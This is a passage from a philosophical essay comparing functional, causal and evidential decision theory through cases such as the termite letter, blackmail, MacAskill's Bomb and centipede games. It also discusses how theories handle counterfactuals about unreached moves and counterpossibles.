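An FDT agent can imagine a different observation, but she can't treat every unwelcome fact as something her policy could change. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which a house may have termites that would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter in only two cases: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would then mean that there are no termites. An FDT agent sees that her policy affects whether she gets the letter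 but not whether she has termites. If *t* is the probability of termites, a policy of paying costs $1,000,000*t* + $1,000(1 − *t*) on average and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000*t*. She therefore refuses, even though a refuser who gets the letter can be sure that she has termites.

Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse a blackmailer who asks for only $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never face a similar choice again, so refusing would not deter anyone. FDT can recommend refusing because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since she is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. A reader called James objected that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough, but that depends on the error rate. If exposure would cost $1,000,000, an FDT agent pays the dollar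 when the error rate is above one in a million and refuses when it is below.

Schwarz also makes the more technical objection that FDT, unlike CDT, does not value an action by what would happen if the agent did it. In the blackmail case, FDT values refusing mainly by what happens in situations where there is no letter, and so nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT's defenders should say they are supposing a certain output of the FDT function, rather than supposing that the agent does something.

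A reader called D suggested an everyday example, which Schwarz reworked. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that FDT would advise him to return the $9, and that this amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares keeping $11 with having received only $10, so he returns the $9. But he already has the $20, and Alice can't take any of it back.

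### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives a case, called Bomb, where this reasoning has a more extreme downside. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking Left means slowly burning to death. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left. He put a bomb there if he expected her to take Right, and left the box empty if he expected her to take Left. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the predictor as wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another predictor.

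An FDT agent takes Left. If that is her policy, she will find a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing *L* dollars. Her policy then costs an average of *L* / 10²⁴ dollars, while a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left on seeing a bomb is therefore the better policy unless *L* is more than 10²⁶. But this agent already sees the bomb and knows taking Left will kill her.

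MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of each action's outcome should take the action with the best outcome. She has no uncertain outcomes to average over. In Bomb, she knows that one action would lose her $100 and the other would burn her.

Guaranteed Payoffs seems hard to deny, but it also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. Once she is safe in the city, she knows exactly what she would gain by not paying the driver. If money is all she cares about, the principle requires her to keep it. Someone who thinks she should pay for purely selfish reasons must therefore reject the principle, even if it seems obvious in Bomb.

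### Judging the whole policy

Defenders of FDT reply that we should judge a policy by its results in all the situations it helps bring about. If a trillion trillion agents faced MacAskill's predictor and all had a policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb, about one of them would burn and the rest would pay nothing. If their policy were to take Right, nearly all of them would lose $100. On this view, the agent looking at the bomb has an excellent policy but was unlucky.

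The comparison with betting fits best if the agent facing the bomb actually chose her policy beforehand. A gambler can't take back a placed bet, but the agent can still choose Right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. That may be true of someone who expects to face the same predictor again. It is less clear why the last person in the universe, who never made such a commitment, should act as though she had when the only remaining effect is to kill her.

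Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime might have reason to build one that refuses blackmail, but he denies that this settles what the agent should do once the blackmail letter has arrived. The engineer might get the same result by building a vengeful CDT agent that would rather be exposed than give in. And in a world where someone punished agents for using FDT, the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

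Yudkowsky and Soares exclude that last example as unfair. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that this is hard to make precise. For example, if someone punishes anyone who acts like a stored copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on actions. Schwarz adds that a causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't control.

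One of Yudkowsky and Soares's objections to CDT also applies to FDT in Bomb. They criticised the woman who refused the coin for basing her choice on numbers that didn't match what she expected to happen. The agent in Bomb fully expects to burn if she takes Left, yet FDT has her act on a hypothetical in which she almost certainly finds no bomb. That hypothetical matches what she would have expected before looking into the box, so a defender of FDT has to explain why her earlier expectations should guide her now that she has seen the bomb.

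### Advice that keeps a situation from arising

A commenter on Schwarz's essay, artifax, argued that FDT does worse than CDT mostly in situations that can't occur. A perfect blackmailer never writes to an agent who would refuse, so no FDT agent suffers for refusing. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a perfect predictor leaves box B empty for anyone who would take both boxes, so no CDT agent collects $1,001,000. The one exception artifax allowed was an environment that punishes agents for following FDT.

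An example from the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that a theory's advice for such situations can still matter. A perfect predictor cooks you dinner and serves only dishes that he expects you to eat. If you would eat anything he put in front of you, he might serve you something you hate. If you would refuse the dishes you hate, he won't serve them, so your willingness to refuse affects your dinner even though you never have to do it.

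The commenter contrasted this with what he took to be philosophers' usual practice of holding a theory responsible for its advice even in situations its followers could never be in. Crediting theories for the situations they prevent would also help EDT. The smoking lesion problem requires a correlation between smoking and the lesion, which would not exist if everyone followed EDT and so nobody smoked. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point themselves and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

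If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, it seems unfair to fault a policy of refusing for its results in a situation that it prevents. The policy matters because it keeps the blackmailer from sending the letter, but nobody who would follow it ever suffers the consequences of refusing. If an FDT agent did receive a letter, she would have to conclude that the blackmailer wasn't a perfect predictor or that she wasn't going to refuse after all.

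Another commenter, dxu, suggested that a person holding the letter should doubt whether she is real or only hypothetical, and that her decision determines which she is. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He seems right, because an imagined person doesn't hold a letter, although a predictor might run a simulation of her that couldn't tell whether it was a simulation.

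Schwarz had a fallible blackmailer in mind all along, and artifax's defence fails if predictions can be wrong. Suppose the error rate is 0.09% and 10,000 people would refuse to pay. Nine of them get letters and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9,000,000 in total. If all 10,000 would pay, they would lose $10,000,000 in total. Refusing is cheaper overall, but each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying. With a lower error rate, fewer people would be in this position, but each would still face the same choice.

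Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population, though he doesn't see this advantage in his case of the woman deciding whether to have a child. But he thinks a fairer test is to compare how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. On that test, the nine people with letters would do better by following CDT. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

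So when the predictor is fallible, it is reasonable to fault FDT for what happens to the nine. Whether the fault is serious depends on whether an agent should choose as she would have wanted to before learning her situation or as she wants to now. The average result doesn't settle this, because it already gives weight to situations that the person with the letter knows she isn't in.

### Erasing what the agent knows

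In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong proposes avoiding the inconsistent hypotheticals by starting from alternatives that are consistent with what the agent knows. If there are several, she can compare them and choose the best. In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, anyone who sees a full box is certain to take only that box, so the question of what she should do, taken literally, has only one possible answer.

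Leong makes the question a real one by removing the agent's knowledge that box B is full, along with anything that reveals what she will decide. Two consistent scenarios remain. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The question is then no longer only about an agent who has already seen the million. Leong asks which kind of agent ends up richer, and the answer is the one who takes one box.

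The predictor's rule depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but an agent who would take both boxes can never see a full one. A program can still respond to a description of a situation it could never be in, so Leong solves this by having the predictor give the agent's program an input that represents a full box and check what it returns.

Erasing too much is also a problem. Suppose agents who take one box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while agents who take both can choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If we erase everything about how the agent makes decisions, taking one box no longer has a single result, because some one-boxers would then choose the smaller prize. Leong therefore compares policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then choose the $10,000,000.

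He applies the same method to the five-and-ten problem. The agent forgets that it maximises money and remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability, so it can compare the possible strategies without contradiction. He thinks the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten something.

The commenter who described the dinner objected that there are too many ways to choose what to forget, so the proposal only moves the difficulty to that choice. He also wanted agents to be able to evaluate their own options, but Leong mostly imagines a theorist outside the problem deciding what to forget, and an agent inside it has no such help. Leong replied that the rival approach has no rule for which inconsistent actions to consider, and that given a rule for forgetting, the remaining alternatives will at least be consistent.

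The proposal also has trouble with fallible predictors. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a full box is consistent with taking either one box or both, so there is no contradiction to remove. The agent would choose the best alternative consistent with what she sees, which is to take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. In Bomb, she would take Right. To recommend one-boxing with a fallible predictor, Leong would need a reason other than consistency to erase her observation of the money. Otherwise his advice would change as soon as the predictor's accuracy fell slightly below 100%.

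## Moves in games that rational players never reach

Game theorists arrived at the same question independently by studying games in which players take turns and see each other's moves. To choose a first move, a player must consider what the others would do later, including at positions that rational players never reach. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that deliberation requires reasoning about situations the agent knows will never arise. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann making a similar point, that decisions can't be discussed without counterfactuals.

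### A game of taking and passing

Suppose two players, A and B, can each take or pass. A moves first, then B, then A again, and the game ends as soon as someone takes.

| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes at his first move | $1 | $0 |
| A passes and B takes | $0 | $2 |
| Both pass and A takes at his last move | $3 | $1 |
| A passes at his last move too | $2 | $4 |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts at the end. At his last move A would take, since $3 is more than $2. B would therefore get only $1 by passing, so she would take $2. That would leave A with nothing, so he takes $1 at his first move, which ends the game. Both players would have done better by reaching A's last move.

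Robert Rosenthal introduced games of this kind, called centipede games, in 1981. Backward induction predicts that players will stop the game immediately, but Brandenburger (2001) notes in *The Power of Paradox* that people in laboratory experiments don't.

A's choice depends on what B would do at a position she never reaches. He takes the $1 only because she would take at her move. If she would pass, he should pass too and collect $3 at the end. The route program also needed the length of a journey it would not recommend. Unlike that length, B's choice depends on a belief, the one she would hold about A after he had passed.

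Now suppose the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. If backward induction is right, A takes at once and B never gets to move. What should she believe if she finds herself with a move to make? Let *r* be the probability she would then give to A's passing again. Passing would be worth

4*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r*

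and taking would be worth 2, so she should pass if *r* is more than one third.

| B's explanation for A's first pass | Chance that A passes again | B's better move |
|---|---|---|
| A made a rare slip | close to 0 | take |
| A hoped B would pass, so that he could take $3 | 0 | take |
| A always passes | 1 | pass |

What A should do depends on how B would explain getting a turn. A theory on which B never gets a turn therefore still needs to specify what she would believe if she did.

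Bonanno illustrates the difficulty with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would. He reasons that many of his friends are level-headed and afraid of heights, so it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that they all went mad at once. He keeps his belief that his friends are sensible and rejects his father's assumption that nothing is wrong with the bridge. B must likewise decide which of her beliefs to keep.

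A might try to exploit B's uncertainty. In an example of Brandenburger's, adapted to these payoffs, A thinks B gives a 50% chance to his passing twice. Passing would then be worth $2.50 to her, so he expects her to pass and plans to take $3 afterwards. But B expects him to take at the end, so she takes $2 and leaves him with nothing. Both players are rational and each believes that the other is, but A believes that B doubts his rationality. Common knowledge of rationality would rule out this bluff.

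### Aumann's theorem and its critics

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where players see every earlier move, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. The theorem uses a strong condition he called substantive rationality, which requires each player to be disposed to act rationally at every position where it would be their turn, including positions they know they won't reach. In the game above, B knows at the start that A would take at his last move, so her best plan is to take at hers. A knows this, so he takes immediately.

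The economist Ken Binmore disputes the counterfactual "if A passed, B would take". He has argued since 1987 that rational players would not necessarily continue with backward induction after someone departed from it. B might reasonably pass if she thought A was likely to pass again.

Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) concerns a different counterfactual: "if A passed, the players' rationality would still be common knowledge." Backward induction in this game requires less than common knowledge. A needs to know that B is rational and that she knows he would take at his last move, but B doesn't need to know that A knows this. If A passes, B can then suppose that he misjudged her and still consider him rational. Common knowledge rules out that explanation and provides no other.

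Stalnaker disputes the claim that "if A passed, B would still believe that he would take at his last move". *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) quotes his objection that Aumann's argument "conflates epistemic and causal independence". A's first pass can be evidence that he will pass again even if it doesn't cause him to. Stalnaker (1998) argues in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends partly on how the player would revise her beliefs after a surprise.

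Stalnaker also stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply the backward-induction solution, which seems to contradict Aumann's theorem. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, explains that both could be right, even though they appear to use the same definitions, because they interpreted "if B reached her move, she would choose rationally" differently. Aumann judges B's plan by what she knows at the start of the game. Stalnaker supposes that A has already passed, lets B revise her beliefs about A, and then asks whether her choice would be rational.

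Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how B should explain a pass by A, because it evaluates her plan using the beliefs she held before A moved. Aumann compared common knowledge of rationality to the ideal gas of physics, an idealization that real cases rarely meet. He didn't claim that players have this common knowledge or ought to have it.

He also rejected the objection that backward induction undermines itself, and Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, found a way around the dispute for this kind of game. His later proof requires players to be rational only at positions they actually reach. Applied to the three-move game, it goes as follows:

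1. Suppose play reaches A's last move. He takes, so B gets $1. She knew he would, and she could have had $2 by taking earlier, so she was irrational to pass. Play therefore never reaches A's last move.
2. Suppose play reaches B's move. It goes no further, so she takes and A gets nothing. He knew she would, and he could have had $1, so he was irrational to pass. Play therefore never reaches B's move.

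This leaves only A's first move, where he takes. The proof assumes nothing about what B would do if A passed, but it still compares what players do with what they could have done instead. Aumann acknowledges that a small counterfactual component remains and that the weaker condition doesn't guarantee backward induction in every game.

The proof also relies on a weak standard of rationality. A player is irrational only if he knows of a choice that would pay him more, so A can rationally take the $1 as long as he doesn't know that B would pass. To judge whether taking is his best bet, he has to estimate how likely she is to pass. Passing pays him $3 if she passes too and nothing if she doesn't, so he should pass if he thinks the chance that she will is above one third.

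### Impossible moves as improbable ones

Ordinary probability theory doesn't determine what B should believe after an event to which she gave probability zero. Brandenburger shows that this gap can change A's choice too. Suppose B is certain that A will take at once. She then expects to get nothing whether she plans to take or to pass, so either plan is rational. A can believe that B is rational and still expect her to pass, which makes passing rational for him too. In Brandenburger's example, both players are rational, each believes the other is, and so on without limit, yet A passes. But B will see A pass, so he shouldn't expect her to keep ruling it out.

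Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy in 1975, which game theorists call the trembling hand. When a player chooses a move, there is a small chance that his hand slips and he makes a different one. Suppose the chance is 1% at each move, and that slips are independent of one another. If A intends to take, B still has a 1% chance of getting a move. If she gets one, she concludes that he slipped, and puts the chance that he will slip again at only 1%. Passing is worth $1.03 to her on average and taking is worth $2, so she intends to take. A deliberate pass would therefore earn A only about three cents on average, so he does better to take the $1. Taking remains his better move as the chance of a slip shrinks towards zero.

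Selten's approach gives B a definite belief, but it changes the question. Originally, she had to explain how someone she knew to be rational could have made an irrational move. In Selten's version, she knows that rational players sometimes make mistakes, so a pass is unlikely but possible.

The approach also depends on which mistakes players are likely to make. Suppose one player in a thousand has a fault that makes him always pass. The others mean to take at their first opportunity, but one time in a thousand they pass by mistake. After seeing A pass, B should think it about equally likely that he is faulty or that he slipped. The chance that he will pass again is therefore about one half, so passing is worth about $2.50 to her. She should pass, and an ordinary player who knew this would pass on purpose to take $3 later.

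B's conclusion stays the same if faults and slips become rarer at the same rate, so making mistakes rarer cannot determine what she should believe about them. In the Cosmic Ray Problem, too, an untaken action had a small positive probability, but the agent associated it with an expensive hospital visit.

Another remedy ranks possibilities instead of giving the unexpected ones small probabilities. B's main hypothesis is that A takes at once, but she also has a second hypothesis that she considers infinitely less likely, and perhaps a third. If two of her plans do equally well under the main hypothesis, she uses the next one to decide between them. She should take if that hypothesis is that A passes once and then takes, and pass if it is that he passes twice.

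Brandenburger reports that, with beliefs of this kind, common belief in rationality does lead A to take at once in centipede games. To believe that A is rational, B must consider his rational plans infinitely more likely than his irrational ones. It can be rational for A to pass in the hope that B will pass too, but only if he then takes the $3. If B explains his pass this way, she should take before he can.

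The same condition doesn't guarantee backward induction in every game. In another of Brandenburger's examples, the players move in the same order but always receive equal payoffs. Each gets $2 if A takes at once, $1 if B takes, nothing if A takes at his last move, and $3 if nobody takes. Under backward induction, both keep passing. But suppose B's second hypothesis is that A would pass once and then take. She would take at her move to avoid getting nothing, so A takes immediately and each gets $2. B's belief costs each of them a dollar, and she never learns whether it was true because A never passes.

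Her belief seems odd, since A would hardly give up $2 to take nothing later. If he passed, he would more plausibly be aiming for $3. But B can reason this way only if the model includes a version of A who expects her to pass, and Brandenburger's example has no such version. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi proved that if a model includes every belief the players might have, common belief in rationality does lead to the backward-induction path.

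### Outcomes that contradict their own prediction

Fourny and colleagues try to avoid assumptions about unreached positions altogether. They assume that players predict the outcome correctly and would have predicted any other outcome correctly too. An outcome can then be the solution only if players who foresaw it would still bring it about. In the three-move game, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose the players predict that B will take at her move. A would get nothing, so he would take $1 first and make the prediction false. They discard this outcome.
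2. If A passes, the remaining outcomes pay him $3 or $2. Both are better than $1, so he passes.
3. The players have already ruled out B's taking, so she passes.
4. A takes $3 and leaves B with $1.

Both players do better than under backward induction. Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game of this type without chance events or ties has exactly one surviving outcome. No other outcome would be better for both players.

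B's move is hard to justify, because she settles for $1 when A has already passed and she could take $2. The reply is that A would have foreseen her taking the $2 and would never have given her a turn. Fourny and colleagues compare this reasoning to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It is especially close to the version with transparent boxes, because B can see that A has passed. Her policy helps determine whether she faces the choice at all, just as a policy of refusing to pay a perfect blackmailer helps determine whether one is blackmailed. Someone who thinks an agent should take a visible $1,000 as well as the million will presumably think B should take her $2.

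This method needs no beliefs about unreached positions, but it still uses hypotheticals about untaken moves. In step 1, the players reject a prediction because A would respond to it by taking $1, though he never does. Fourny and colleagues see no paradox in this, because the supposition is only used to refute the prediction, much as in a proof by contradiction.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the method to games in which players move simultaneously. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee herself at least 1 by defecting, so the method discards both outcomes in which someone gets 0. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to the other remaining outcome, so they cooperate. They needn't run the same program, or even be perfect predictors, as long as they believe that they would predict each other correctly whatever they did.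 In some simultaneous games, however, the method discards every outcome and so gives no solution.

### Illegal moves in chess

The rules of the taking game allow A to pass, so B's position is impossible only if we assume enough about the players to rule out A's passing. A counterfactual about B's position is a counterpossible only if we keep those assumptions while supposing that A passes.

Some examples from chess involve moves that the rules forbid. Morales Carbonell's *Game Counterpossibles* describes a position in which White has a pawn one step from the far end of the board, where it can become another piece. Under current rules it must become a white piece, and White cannot win on this move. But if White turned it into a black knight, the knight would block the black king's escape and White would win. This claim seems true because of where the pieces stand, but under vacuism it is trivially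 true, and so is the claim that White would lose. Timothy Williamson would presumably attribute the impression that the position matters to the same mental shortcut he blames in the Hobbes example.

A vacuist could also reply that the example is about a slightly different game, in which such a move is legal. Morales Carbonell answers that the rules of chess have changed in the past to exclude this kind of promotion, and that it is natural to say chess changed rather than that a new game replaced it. That is plausible, but it may make the example less relevant to arithmetic. If "chess" can refer to a game whose rules might have been different, then the "if" clause could be possible after all, just as the number on the driver's door could have been even.

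Morales Carbonell makes only a restricted case for non-trivial counterpossibles. He thinks they help in working out whether a chess position could have arisen in a legal game, and in considering changes to the rules. For example, a puzzle-solver may show that a white bishop could not have reached its square by tracing the routes it would have taken and finding each one blocked by a white pawn that has never moved. He doubts that such conditionals can directly guide a player's moves, since anyone who acted on the one about the black knight would break the rules. Peter Suber's game Nomic, in which players can change the rules as a move, might be an exception. B needs more ordinary guidance, because A can legally pass, and she would then have to choose.

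## Which impossibilities should a decision theory have to consider?

The last step in Soares's defence was that something every such procedure does can't be a defect in any one of them. This needs a qualification, because a fault can be universal. Every flat map of the world distorts something, since nobody can flatten a sphere without stretching it. A sailor can't fairly complain that her chart distorts something, but she can complain if it distorts the angles she steers by when another chart would have distorted only the areas.

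Every procedure that evaluates an action and then rejects it has described something that won't happen, so this alone can't make one theory worse than another. A theory might still have agents imagine the wrong things, which was Soares's own complaint about CDT. Considering actions that won't be taken also doesn't justify considering other kinds of impossibility. The route program estimates a journey that won't take place, but it doesn't have to suppose that its own five lines of code return a different answer. FDT does require suppositions like that, so its defenders need a further argument.

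### The parity claim

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that FDT agents are deluded because they act as though they could control mathematical functions and past events. They argue that a CDT agent in a deterministic world can take only one action, yet she does well by imagining several and comparing them. Likewise, an FDT agent's function can return only one output for a given input, and she does well by imagining several outputs. They describe the difference using types and tokens. If a page contains the word "road" twice, it contains two tokens of one type. A CDT agent imagines changing a token, her own act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type. They claim that any principled objection to the idea of controlling the type also applies to controlling the token.

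FDT has a good answer to the complaint that an agent can't control her function's output because its value was never open. Anyone who makes this complaint also has to explain how a CDT agent controls an act that the past and the laws of nature had already settled. The usual explanation is that the act depends on her deliberation. An FDT agent can say the same about her function's output, since she calculates it by deliberating.

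A critic might instead point out that some consistent world contains the driver going south, such as the one with Lewis's small miracle, but no consistent world contains a different value of a fixed function. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that the versions of CDT due to Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly never appeal to impossible propositions, and that even Pearl's approach probably doesn't when it evaluates ordinary options. The difference matters in practice because ordinary logic helps to work out what else would be true if a possible supposition held, but allows any conclusion from an impossible one.

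Some defenders of FDT answer that the consistent world may be the wrong one to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares compare CDT's method to imagining that a calculator gets a sum wrong, which is possible but doesn't show what working calculators do. Suzie's bet on the ancient past also showed that someone who reasons with consistent hypotheticals can lose money. Neither point shows that inconsistent hypotheticals are better.

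They also call the lack of a theory of counterpossibles a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent only needs to know how a particular forecast would change, not how all of mathematics would. People already seem somewhat able to notice when others are predicting them and to take this into account.

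The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true is exploring something that may be true, but an agent that has worked out its own output is more like a mathematician who has already seen the proof. The task's modest scope is a better reason for optimism.

Schwarz also points out that an act, unlike a function's output, happens at a particular time and place. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event went differently. But if we suppose that a function returned a different output for one input, it is unclear what should happen to its outputs for other inputs. If the route program had returned "south" on Tuesday's map, would it still have returned "north" on Wednesday's map, which differs by one minute? If not, FDT might recommend an action in one problem because of the benefits of a different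 action in another.

In the formal version of FDT, each input has its own variable, so an agent can change one output and leave the others alone. But one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples requires many outputs to change together. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and she would pay $1,000 to skip each trip. Suppose she needs 40 trips. If she imagines changing only this week's output, going costs her $1,000 and achieves nothing, because she will skip the other 39. If she imagines changing all 40 outputs, going is worth

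$1,000,000 − 40 × $1,000 = $960,000

Yudkowsky and Soares say she goes, because next week's decision is similar to this week's in the relevant ways. But next week the date will be different and she will be slightly fitter, so the inputs are not identical. FDT needs a rule for how similar two inputs must be before their outputs change together.

### What experiments can show

Even if the parity claim is right, it shows only that both theories need an account of their hypotheticals. CDT has several detailed accounts, although each gives bad advice about some bets on the past or the laws of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's formula has shakier philosophical foundations than CDT's.

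CDT's account is also less complete than it seems, even apart from the conflict that Gallow says determinism creates. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal graph for CDT must represent the agent's action as a single node. A detailed description of the agent would contain transistors or neurons instead, so someone has to decide which of them make up the action. This could be difficult if an agent had spread itself across several machines. Updateless decision theory, FDT's close relative, also needs a way to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them, which Soares and Fallenstein consider significantly harder.

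The theories differ most in how an agent could gather evidence. To find out whether closing a lane on the north road slows traffic on the south road, a city can toss a coin each morning, close the lane on heads, and compare the two sets of days. The coin has nothing to do with the weather or the holidays, so a large and lasting difference must come from the lane. An agent can't run this kind of experiment on arithmetic, because it can't change whether 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether Pearl's framework could ever provide a satisfactory way to discover mathematical dependence.

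An experiment in which agents in Newcomb's problem choose by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee wouldn't test FDT's claim, because the coin bypasses the decision function that the predictor modelled. One-boxers and two-boxers would find box B full equally often, as a causal theorist would expect, so the experiment would show no dependence of the box's contents on the choice.

Randomising the programs would be better. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 robots and installs a one-boxing program in a randomly chosen half and a two-boxing program in the rest. The predictor then inspects them. If it is 99% accurate, about 495 of the one-boxing robots would find the million, compared with about five of the two-boxing robots. This would be good evidence that the contents of the box depend on which program a robot runs.

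However, the experiment supports only Kocurek's version of the supposition, in which the agent could have been running a different program. Swapping the programs in our robots would not affect a machine that aliens had independently built to run one of those programs, so the experiment would not be evidence of everything FDT requires. It doesn't show what would happen if a fixed function had a different value.

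A defender of FDT can reply that we don't need to change arithmetic to discover that two calculators both add. We can enter a thousand sums into each and check that they agree, or inspect their circuits and prove that they always will. This seems right for exact copies, but it doesn't settle how to treat systems that agree only some of the time. Kocurek suspects that no single account of mathematical dependence works everywhere and suggests developing separate ones for particular applications.

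### Four rules for what to vary

Any method of building hypotheticals has to specify what changes with the agent's choice and what stays the same. There are at least four candidates:

- **Act rule:** vary the act and its effects, and hold everything else fixed, as CDT does.
- **Function rule:** vary the function's output and whatever depends on it, as FDT does.
- **Consistency rule:** allow any hypothetical that doesn't contradict what the agent knows.
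- **Results rule:** use whichever hypotheticals earn the most for agents who rely on them.

We can test them on two opponents from Soares and Fallenstein, using the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. One opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The other is an exact copy of the agent written in a different programming language.

| | Opponent that matches 80% of the time | Exact copy in another language |
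|---|---|---|
| Act rule | Defect | Defect |
| Function rule | No answer until the agent knows why they match | Cooperate, if the agent recognises the copy |
| Consistency rule | No answer | Cooperate after proving that the programs match, but no answer before |
| Results rule | Depends on what counts as a result | Depends on how the agent gathers results |

### An opponent that usually matches

The act rule is the easiest to apply. It always favours defecting, although defectors average only 1.4 against this opponent and cooperators average 1.6. The rule gives an answer unless it is unclear which event is the agent's act, as with the agent spread across several machines.

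The function rule leads to cooperation if the opponent works out the agent's move and then reverses it 20% of the time. The players' moves could also match 80% of the time if the opponent ran an exact copy of the agent's program 60% of the time and tossed a fair coin otherwise. Or they might match that often because both players went to a school that inclined most pupils towards the same move, although the two reason in quite different ways. In that case, the opponent's move doesn't depend on the agent's function, so FDT recommends defecting, as it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

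Let *s* be the probability that the opponent's move would follow a change in the agent's output, and *c* the probability that the opponent cooperates if its move is independent:

EU(cooperate) = 2*s* + 2*c*(1 − *s*)

EU(defect) = 1*s* + (2*c* + 1)(1 − *s*)

The difference is 2*s* − 1, so the agent should cooperate if *s* is more than one half. For the part-time copy *s* is 0.6, and for the schoolmate it is zero. The agent can't work out which figure to use just from knowing that an opponent matches 80% of the time.

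Demski and Garrabrant raise the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and less control over approximate ones, but they don't know how this would work. *Cheating Death in Damascus* applies FDT to a twin who may be running only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, but says that a full statement of the theory requires a notion of similarity between algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein also leave open what happens to an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or to a player who relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

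In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that FDT can make the rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. This need not be a problem if *s* falls gradually as the programs become less alike. When *s* is close to one half, the two options are worth almost the same, so it hardly matters which one the agent takes. The objection is more serious if programs either count as the same or don't. Changing one line of the opponent's code could then reduce *s* from 1 to 0, and cooperating would go from being worth 1 more than defecting to being worth 1 less.

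Under the consistency rule, all four outcomes remain, because the agent knows that the opponent usually matches her but not that it always will. The rule doesn't determine how to weight these outcomes. We could require each hypothetical to preserve the 80% figure, but that amounts to following EDT, which would have the agent cooperate with the schoolmate too. If the opponent always matched her, only the two matching outcomes would remain and she would cooperate. The rule therefore has the same weakness as Leong's proposal to erase some of the agent's knowledge, because it stops recommending cooperation when the match is slightly imperfect.

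The consistency rule can also exclude useful hypotheticals. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by answering honestly, and he is good at predicting how Alice reasons. If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it, but she loses 25 cents if she hides it and Bob thinks both cards are equally likely.

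If Alice's policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. This policy costs her an average of 50 cents, while always hiding her card costs 25 cents. To see this while holding a low card, she has to imagine holding a high one, which contradicts what she sees. People who think she should show the low card and save the 25 cents won't consider the larger average loss a fault in the rule.

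The results rule does not avoid all these difficulties. People who cooperate with their schoolmates earn 1.6 on average and people who defect earn 1.4, exactly as with the part-time copy. Yet each cooperator would have earned 1 more by defecting, because the schoolmate's move would have stayed the same. To apply the rule, we have to decide whether the result of cooperating is what cooperators earn on average or how much better or worse they do than if they had defected. The second reading requires a hypothetical about defecting, which is the kind of hypothetical the rule was meant to help us construct.

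### A copy in another language

The act rule ignores both the copying and the language, so both programs defect.

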